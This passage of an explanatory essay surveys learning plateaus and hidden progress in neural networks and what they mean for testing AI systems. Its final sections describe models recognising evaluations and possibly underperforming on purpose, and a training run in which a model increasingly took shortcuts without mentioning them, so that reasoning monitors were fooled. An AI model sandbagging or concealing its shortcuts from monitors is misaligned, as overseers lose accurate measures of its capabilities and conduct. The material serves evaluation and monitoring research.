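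In two of the network designs, with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that raise their input to a power, the error fell from the beginning, without a plateau. As with Morse code, whether learning stalled depended on the learner's method as well as on the task.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out in detail what a network was learning while its score stayed flat. The task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

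The trained network adds two numbers by representing each as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. If the circle is divided into 113 equal steps, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. These add up to 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 37. The network does this at five frequencies at once, each with a different step size, and combines the results. The loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from the output, and fell when they removed everything except the five.

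They then went back to the saved copies and computed two new losses. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, and so measures how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. If the network gets those right by memorising them, removing the frequencies should do little harm. Together, the two measures divided training into three phases:

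- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, loss on new pairs stayed flat. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on rotation.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded and loss on new pairs dropped suddenly.

Weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight, seems to drive the last two phases, because rotation needs smaller weights than memorising. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds three stages, with weight decay removing the frequencies the network does not need.

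This is about the clearest case of hidden progress in any learner, but Nanda and colleagues found it in retrospect. Calculating either loss requires knowing the five frequencies this network ended up with, and another training run may settle on different ones. A researcher watching at pass 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. The concentration of the weights on a few frequencies can be measured without knowing them in advance, but it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the ordinary test score was changing too. The total size of the weights fell earlier, but that alone doesn't show what a network is learning.

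The measures are also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracked progress in addition and another in multiplication. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the change would happen. In a comment under his earlier post, *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda said that using the word "grokking" for both people and networks might be only a vague analogy.

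### Giving the network the missing part

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied stalls that count as plateaus because the networks made some progress first. In the main task, the input is a row of 16 numbers. The first output should copy the first input. Each later output should be the sum of the input at that position and the one before it, replaced by its remainder after division by 17. For example, an input beginning 5, 9, 14 should give 5, 14, 6, because 9 + 14 is 23, which leaves a remainder of 6. The network trained on new examples at every step, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

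It soon learned to copy the first number and then stalled on the sums. At this stage it tended to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of different positions also became nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

To add the right numbers, the network has to take information from the right positions. That is the job of its attention layer, which gives each position a score for how much it should contribute. Gopalani and Hu defined progress as the share of attention that goes to the correct positions:

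APM = Σ_Ω |A_ij| / Σ |A_ij|

A_ij is the score that input position j gets when the network computes output i, and Ω is the set of correct pairs. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of the scores going to correct pairs rose noticeably. The outputs also became less repetitive, so someone who read the answers rather than only scoring them would have seen a change too.

Gopalani and Hu altered the attention layer to test whether better attention caused the leap. When they multiplied the scores of the correct positions by 10 from the start, the network learned faster and its representations became less alike. When they multiplied the same scores by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer. They also gave new networks the attention settings from a trained network and trained only the remaining layers, and the plateau disappeared. The plateau remained when they instead gave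 new networks other trained parts, such as the layers that do the arithmetic.

Nobody could have run the same experiment on Bryan and Harter's telegraphers, because it would have meant giving them perfect letter habits overnight. The result is strong evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs this plateau, though Gopalani and Hu acknowledge that it doesn't explain why attention is slow to learn. They could define their measure before training because they already knew which positions mattered, and they did not use it to forecast the step when the loss would fall.

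They found similar repetition and look-alike representations early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers have published copies saved throughout training. In Pythia, the average similarity between representations rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. The symptoms therefore also appear in larger models, but these findings don't show that attention causes them there.

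### When very little is moving

Some plateaus come from the shape of the training problem. Suppose two hidden units start out almost alike but must learn different functions. Each receives nearly the same gradient, so training changes them in nearly the same way and they stay almost alike. Researchers in the 1990s traced many plateaus to this kind of symmetry, and for a time people thought such plateaus were inevitable.

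Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, asked why practitioners now seldom see plateaus. They analysed a network with two hidden units as it learned to imitate another of the same design. As they made the input values smaller, the plateau became longer but also lower, meaning that the loss during it was closer to its final value. They suggest that training on a well-known set of handwritten digits, which seems to produce no plateaus, may pass through a long, low one that would barely show on a chart of the loss.

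A network that is changing slowly can still be making hidden progress. If the difference between two units starts at a millionth and doubles every 100 steps, it takes about 2,000 steps to reach 1, and for most of that time the loss hardly changes. A researcher who measured the difference on a logarithmic scale would see steady progress. But a stalled network may also be making no progress, and *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) describes how that can happen.

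They studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one moment at a time and carry a state forward, on tasks that require waiting before a response. To wait, the network needs a region where its state changes very slowly. Dinc and colleagues call the centre of such a region a ghost, because it is what remains when two resting points have merged and vanished. Their simplest model has one state κ and one trainable number r:

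dκ/dt = r + κ²

Starting from 0, the state stays small for about π/(2√r) time units, then rises sharply and switches the output on. A wait of 10 time units requires r to be about 0.025, and a wait of 100 requires about 0.00025. Changing r by 0.001 is harmless in the first task but can push r below zero in the second. The two resting points then return, the state settles at one of them, and the output never switches on. If the output is very confident, the gradient nearly vanishes and training cannot correct the mistake.

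Dinc and colleagues call this a no-learning zone. In small recurrent networks, ghosts formed before the sudden improvement, so those networks were building something useful while their loss was flat. A network stuck in a no-learning zone may have an equally flat loss, but it isn't building anything useful, and more training at the same settings won't help. Dinc and colleagues recommend making the network's output less confident or letting training adjust more of its connections.

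### Sudden switches in people and in networks

In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of task to 99 people and 99 networks. The human participants saw a cloud of coloured dots and learned which of two keys to press based on which way the dots moved. The dots in some clouds moved so incoherently that people scored only about 60% on them. After 400 trials, colour also began to predict the right key, but participants were not told this.

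Löwe and colleagues counted an improvement as sudden if it was steeper than any in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By that standard, 49 of the people and 46 of the networks switched suddenly. Of the 49 people, 39 also reported using colour.

Each network had just two inputs, one for motion and one for colour. It multiplied each input by a weight and a gate, and a penalty pulled the gates towards zero. Before colour became useful, its gate was close to zero, so its weight had no visible effect. Yet that weight already averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched to using colour and 0.4 in the others. When Löwe and colleagues gave 99 new networks the larger weights, the share that switched rose from 46% to 71%, which is good evidence that the weights helped cause the switch.

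Löwe and colleagues call the large weights "silent knowledge", but the term overstates what the networks had at first. Colour had predicted nothing up to that point, so the networks had nothing to learn about it. Random noise that the researchers added to training had moved the weights away from zero, which gave those networks a head start by chance. Once colour became useful, they began learning about it within a few trials, before their choices changed, and this early learning does deserve to be called hidden progress.

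The similar numbers of switchers are weak evidence that people learn in the same way as the networks, because the number of networks that switched depended on the settings. None switched without noise, all switched with enough of it, and fewer switched as the penalty on the gates grew. Only one type of penalty reproduced the human pattern, in which some switched, at widely varying times, and others didn't. With an extra layer, only 18% of the networks switched suddenly.

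The networks also had more training than people before the task began, and those that switched took an average of 175 trials to do so, compared with 130 for people. Before switching, these networks did worse on the hardest trials than networks that never switched, whereas people who switched and people who didn't showed no significant difference. The experiment shows that a system that makes only small adjustments can switch suddenly, so a sudden switch in a person doesn't prove a special process of insight. But the experiment can't show what process people use.

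### A language model before it can express an answer

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar gaps in larger models, using copies of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers gave each model phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "are" than to "is". They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the subject is singular or plural.

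By step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, the probe was close to perfect on simple phrases, but the largest model's own choices were still at chance. A model scores each word by multiplying its internal state by a set of numbers for that word, called the word's readout, which also has to be learned in training. In an invented example, the state is (1, 3), and the second number stands for a plural subject. If the readout for "are" minus the readout for "is" equals (−0.5, 0.1), "are" scores 0.2 lower than "is", so the model prefers "is". If the difference later becomes (−0.5, 0.4), the same state makes "are" score 0.7 higher, so the model prefers "are".

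To test whether the readout causes the delay, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The gap between a probe and the model's own predictions took up to 2,048 steps to close with the slowest readout and up to 1,024 with the others. The final losses were nearly the same. This is early evidence, because they ran each version only once and the models were much smaller than Pythia's largest. The delay resembles the human and animal cases in which learners knew something before they showed it, though here the obstacle is a readout that has yet to be trained rather than a lack of reward.

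Probe results can overstate what a model has learned. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could extract the right answers before the model could produce them, on all eight tasks and at every model size. It adds that a probe does some learning itself, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the model can use it.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two other cases in language models. In one, attention patterns that follow grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. The loss dropped sharply as these patterns formed, so the progress was visible in the loss but not in the test scores. In the other, the parts that recall facts formed during a true plateau in factual knowledge. According to the survey, however, nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry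 over to large-scale training.

Researchers can also use one skill to predict how a model will learn another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerged in much the same order in models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. It also used similarities between tasks inside the model to predict the learning curves of some tasks without testing the model on them.

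### Naming the date in advance

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a particular network would learn induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. If "A B" came earlier and "A" appears again, the network should predict "B". Howe fixed the rules for the prediction before the results existed. Howe knew from earlier research that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous item, usually forms first.

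In 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random starting points, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler component passed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and networks that formed it sooner almost always acquired induction sooner. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

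Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new networks. It predicted that induction would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, which was correct for 10 out of 10 networks with a wider design and 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. None of the studies of parity, modular addition or attention had tested its measure this way.

The rule failed when Howe changed the conditions to try to break it. In a language where looking back at the previous item was useful apart from induction, the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required the network's predictions to have begun improving, gave no false alarms there. Halving the size of the training steps more than doubled the wait between alarm and induction, so Howe replaced the fixed wait with a prediction that induction would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times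 the step number at which the alarm went off. This version was right in all 5 new networks.

The proportional rule is also much less precise. If the alarm comes at step 5,300, the forecast for induction is between about steps 5,880 and 7,210, a window of some 1,300 steps. In the original 30 networks, induction always appeared within a range of 1,750 steps, so the rule would have added little to knowing when it appeared in earlier runs. The rule is more useful when new training settings could change when induction appears by thousands of steps.

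Howe had less success with grokking. In one collection of networks trained on arithmetic, no rule could give advance warning while keeping false alarms to 5%. Some networks had built much of the right internal structure but could not generalise, and they showed more signs of progress than the networks that were about to succeed.

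## What carries over to monitoring AI systems, and what does not

Companies that train large language models test them for many skills, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computer networks. Research on human plateaus gives several reasons to check a flat score on a dangerous skill before being reassured by it. Parts of the skill may be improving, the scale may be too coarse, an average may hide differences between individual runs, or the model may do better under other conditions. Researchers can make similar checks on AI systems, and they have already tried some of them in a long dispute over language models.

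### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ability is emergent in this sense if models perform at chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. These abilities included multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. If abilities appear this way, tests on small models cannot be used to predict what a larger one will do.

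Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from all-or-nothing scoring. When they used graded measures instead, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), the jumps they examined became gradual curves.

Later work found jumps in performance that appear even on a continuous measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its examples. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, depending on whether they could add the longer numbers. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer.

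An invented example shows how this can make an ability look sudden. Suppose a successful training run scores 80% and a failed one scores 0%. At five increasing model sizes, 10%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed, so the average score climbs from 8% to 24%, 36%, 48% and 72%. If a developer trains only one model of each size, the most likely set of scores is 0%, 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%. A developer who sees those scores will conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size, although the success rate rises no faster there than at the other sizes. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in their addition experiments, where the most common score jumped while the average rose more smoothly.

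Their result partly supports both Wei and Schaeffer. Individual models do differ sharply, as Wei thought, but not at one fixed size. The chance that a run succeeds changes smoothly, which fits part of Schaeffer's view. There was still a real minimum size, since successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers or two attention heads per layer (a head is a unit that directs attention separately from the others). Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

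The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a case from factual knowledge. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found abrupt changes in the loss, a continuous measure, as they increased either the model's size or the share of biographies. The survey also reports an argument by Krakauer and colleagues that any curve is weak evidence, and that a jump is stronger evidence if researchers can identify what changed inside the model.

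Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such a change in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights. They used ten training runs of each size, with copies saved every 1,000 steps for most of the training. One task was to continue a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all the models with 160 million or more weights did, at widely varying times. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

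The researchers then took attention patterns from the copy after the jump and imposed them on the copy before it. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network could already use the right patterns. They had picked those heads by comparing the two copies, though, which is possible only after the jump. A graded score is still the better one to watch, but a flat graded score does not rule out a jump.

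### Splitting the score

Separate scores for the parts of a task can explain a plateau without revealing any progress during it. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network to produce 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 inputs. Its overall loss had long plateaus and sharp drops. They plotted the loss on each output separately and found that each drop came when the network learned one more output, whose own loss had also been flat until then. Bryan and Harter hoped to find the parts improving steadily while overall performance stayed flat, but in this network the parts also improved in steps.

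In large language models, by contrast, the total loss is averaged over a vast number of tokens and often falls smoothly while individual abilities improve suddenly. Someone waiting for a plateau in the total loss would then get no warning of these jumps.

Component scores are more informative when a model fails for a trivial reason, such as answering in the wrong format. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most of the models scored near zero on a test where guessing gives 25%. A model that guessed in the required format would have scored higher, so these models were failing to use the format. With 10% questions, the runs split into a group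 near zero and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A tester should therefore count the valid answers before measuring how many of them are correct.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games for testing AI systems. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. Humans can solve all the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that leading AI models scored under 1%.

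By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure. In November the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). With the adapter it scored 100% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

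A tester with only the standard setup would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra by 37 points. Similarly, the mice seemed unable to tell two tones apart until the experimenters removed the water tube. But the adapter gives the model a better memory of its own work, whereas removing the tube gave the mice nothing new, so the extra points are not evidence of hidden learning. Anyone assessing risk should still count them, because the people who use a model can give it an adapter too.

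The setup also affects how much a score can rise. When ARC Prize raised the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum, the standard score rose from 38.6% to 62.7%, but the adapter score rose only from 98.4% to 98.6%. The cost of the adapter run fell by 10%, from $19,285 to $17,332, so the model was still improving in a way the score had no room to show. Similarly, the step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 raised the standard score by 7.6 points and the adapter score by 0.1.

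### A series of models is not a learner

The standard scores for March, September and November come from different networks, so the slow start, leap and slowing down that appear when they are plotted are not stages in one network's learning. A developer may change the size, the training data and the method between models. The chart is like a record of the fastest typist in a school each year, where a rise may mean only that a better typist has enrolled, and a flat stretch doesn't mean that any student has stalled.

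Charts of the best score so far are especially misleading, because they show plateaus and leaps even when there is no progress. Suppose ten developers release one model each, in turn, and every score is a random draw from the same range. The first model sets a record. The second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of setting a new record, and so on. The chart will have about three records on average, with flat stretches between them.

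The public can still learn from a series like this what the best available model can do, which may be all a regulator needs. But looking for hidden progress requires testing copies of one model saved during a single training run, with the same setup each time.

### What a saved copy makes possible

Rest is the one human probe with no real counterpart in AI systems, because a saved network doesn't tire and its weights stay the same. If its score changes on a second test, the cause is chance or some change in the setup. Changing the demands does carry over, because a model may do only what its prompt calls for, just as telegraph operators stayed at the speed their job required until a better post required more. Testers can reword the prompt, add tools, allow more reasoning or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task.

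Fine-tuning is the most powerful of these probes, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it can also teach the model the skill being tested. Suppose a model scores 5% on a task, and 60% after training on a hundred examples. It may have had most of the skill already, or it may have learned quickly. The developer can find out more by training a copy saved a month earlier in the same run on the same hundred examples. If that copy also scored 5% beforehand but reaches only 10% afterwards, the model changed in some useful way during the month when its score stayed flat. Psychologists can't make this comparison with a typist, because they can't go back and train her as she was a month ago.

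Testing a copy of an AI system also keeps the tests from acting as practice, because a developer can run a thousand of them without changing the original.

Being able to look inside a network is of limited help. Progress measures worked in small puzzles because researchers knew what the finished solution looked like, but Baherwani and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern to compare with. People outside the company that built a model can often only send it prompts and read its answers, so they are limited to observing behavior, as psychologists are when they time people on a task.

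### Models that recognise a test

People usually know when someone is testing them, and often try harder. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual if the test is about safety, or deliberately do badly if it measures a dangerous skill. Doing badly on purpose would produce a flat score unrelated to what the model had learned. Bryan and Harter had no reason to suspect their students of hiding their speed, but AI developers now check for deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

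The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

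Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a rate of 5% if it recognises half of its tests, and 0.4% if it recognises 96% of them. The model would seem to have improved greatly, although its behaviour in real use had not changed. If recognition made no difference to its behaviour, testers would measure 10% in both cases.

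Some evidence suggests that the difference is not zero. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state review transcripts of its automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Testers could estimate both by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test.

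### When training acts on the measure

Training can also change a measure so that it loses its meaning. Many developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning often shows when the model is taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

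Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement over the same period.

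This was one small run, not part of any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

The same thing can happen to a measure of hidden progress. Suppose a developer notices that a certain attention pattern usually forms before a skill appears, and starts rewarding the pattern to speed up training. The reward will then produce the pattern whether or not the skill is developing, so the pattern will no longer be a useful warning. Using a measure to choose between finished runs has a similar but milder effect. A developer who discards every run that sets off an alarm is left with harmless models and any harmful ones the alarm missed. Developers therefore have reason to keep at least one measure out of both training and selection.

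### How much a probe result is worth

Even a probe that nobody has trained against makes mistakes, and how far to trust its results depends on how common hidden progress is. Suppose a developer examines 1,000 plateaus, and 200 of them hide progress. The probe detects 160 of those (80%) and gives false alarms on 80 of the other 800 (10%). Of the 240 positive results, 160 are correct, so a plateau that tests positive has about a 67% chance of hiding progress. Of the 760 negative results, 40 are missed cases, so a plateau that tests negative still has about a 5% chance.

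Changing the assumptions changes these figures a good deal.

| Share of plateaus with hidden progress | Share of those the probe detects | False alarms | Chance of hidden progress after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |

The last row could describe a model that recognises half of the probes that would have caught it and underperforms on them. In that case the negative result, which a developer would like to rely on, becomes almost three times less reassuring.

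Repeating the probe makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests ten saved copies from a stretch with no hidden progress, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%. Adding a second, different probe helps more. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, two positive results raise the chance in the first row from 67% to 94%. Two probes that rely on the same attention pattern would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add much less.

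### Should a plateau count as a warning?

The best argument for treating a plateau as a warning is that being caught out by a leap in a dangerous skill could be much worse than running an extra round of tests. Suppose it would be twenty times as bad. The tests are then worth running whenever they would prevent the surprise and the chance of a leap is above 5%. Saved copies of a model make such tests fairly easy to run, and experiments on small networks have shown that a flat loss can hide real progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among the limitations of its own assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", meaning from smaller models to larger ones.

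However, nobody knows how often a plateau in a large model precedes a leap. The published cases are a poor guide because researchers mostly study plateaus that ended in a leap. A developer always has many flat scores, some on tests far too hard for the model and others on tests it has already mastered. If every flat score counts as a warning, staff will soon stop paying attention. Watching for plateaus would also miss abilities that jump while the total loss is falling smoothly. And because a plateau doesn't show when a leap will come, a developer can do little in response except test again.

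Plateaus in general probably don't warrant extra testing, but they probably do when the skill is dangerous and the score is near its floor. Developers can learn almost nothing from a flat score in that case, and they should test saved copies of the model with better tools and some fine-tuning before relying on it. For most other skills, scheduled testing is enough. Developers could measure how often plateaus end in leaps, rather than guess, by logging every plateau when it begins, running the same probe on each, and recording a year later which ones had ended in a leap.
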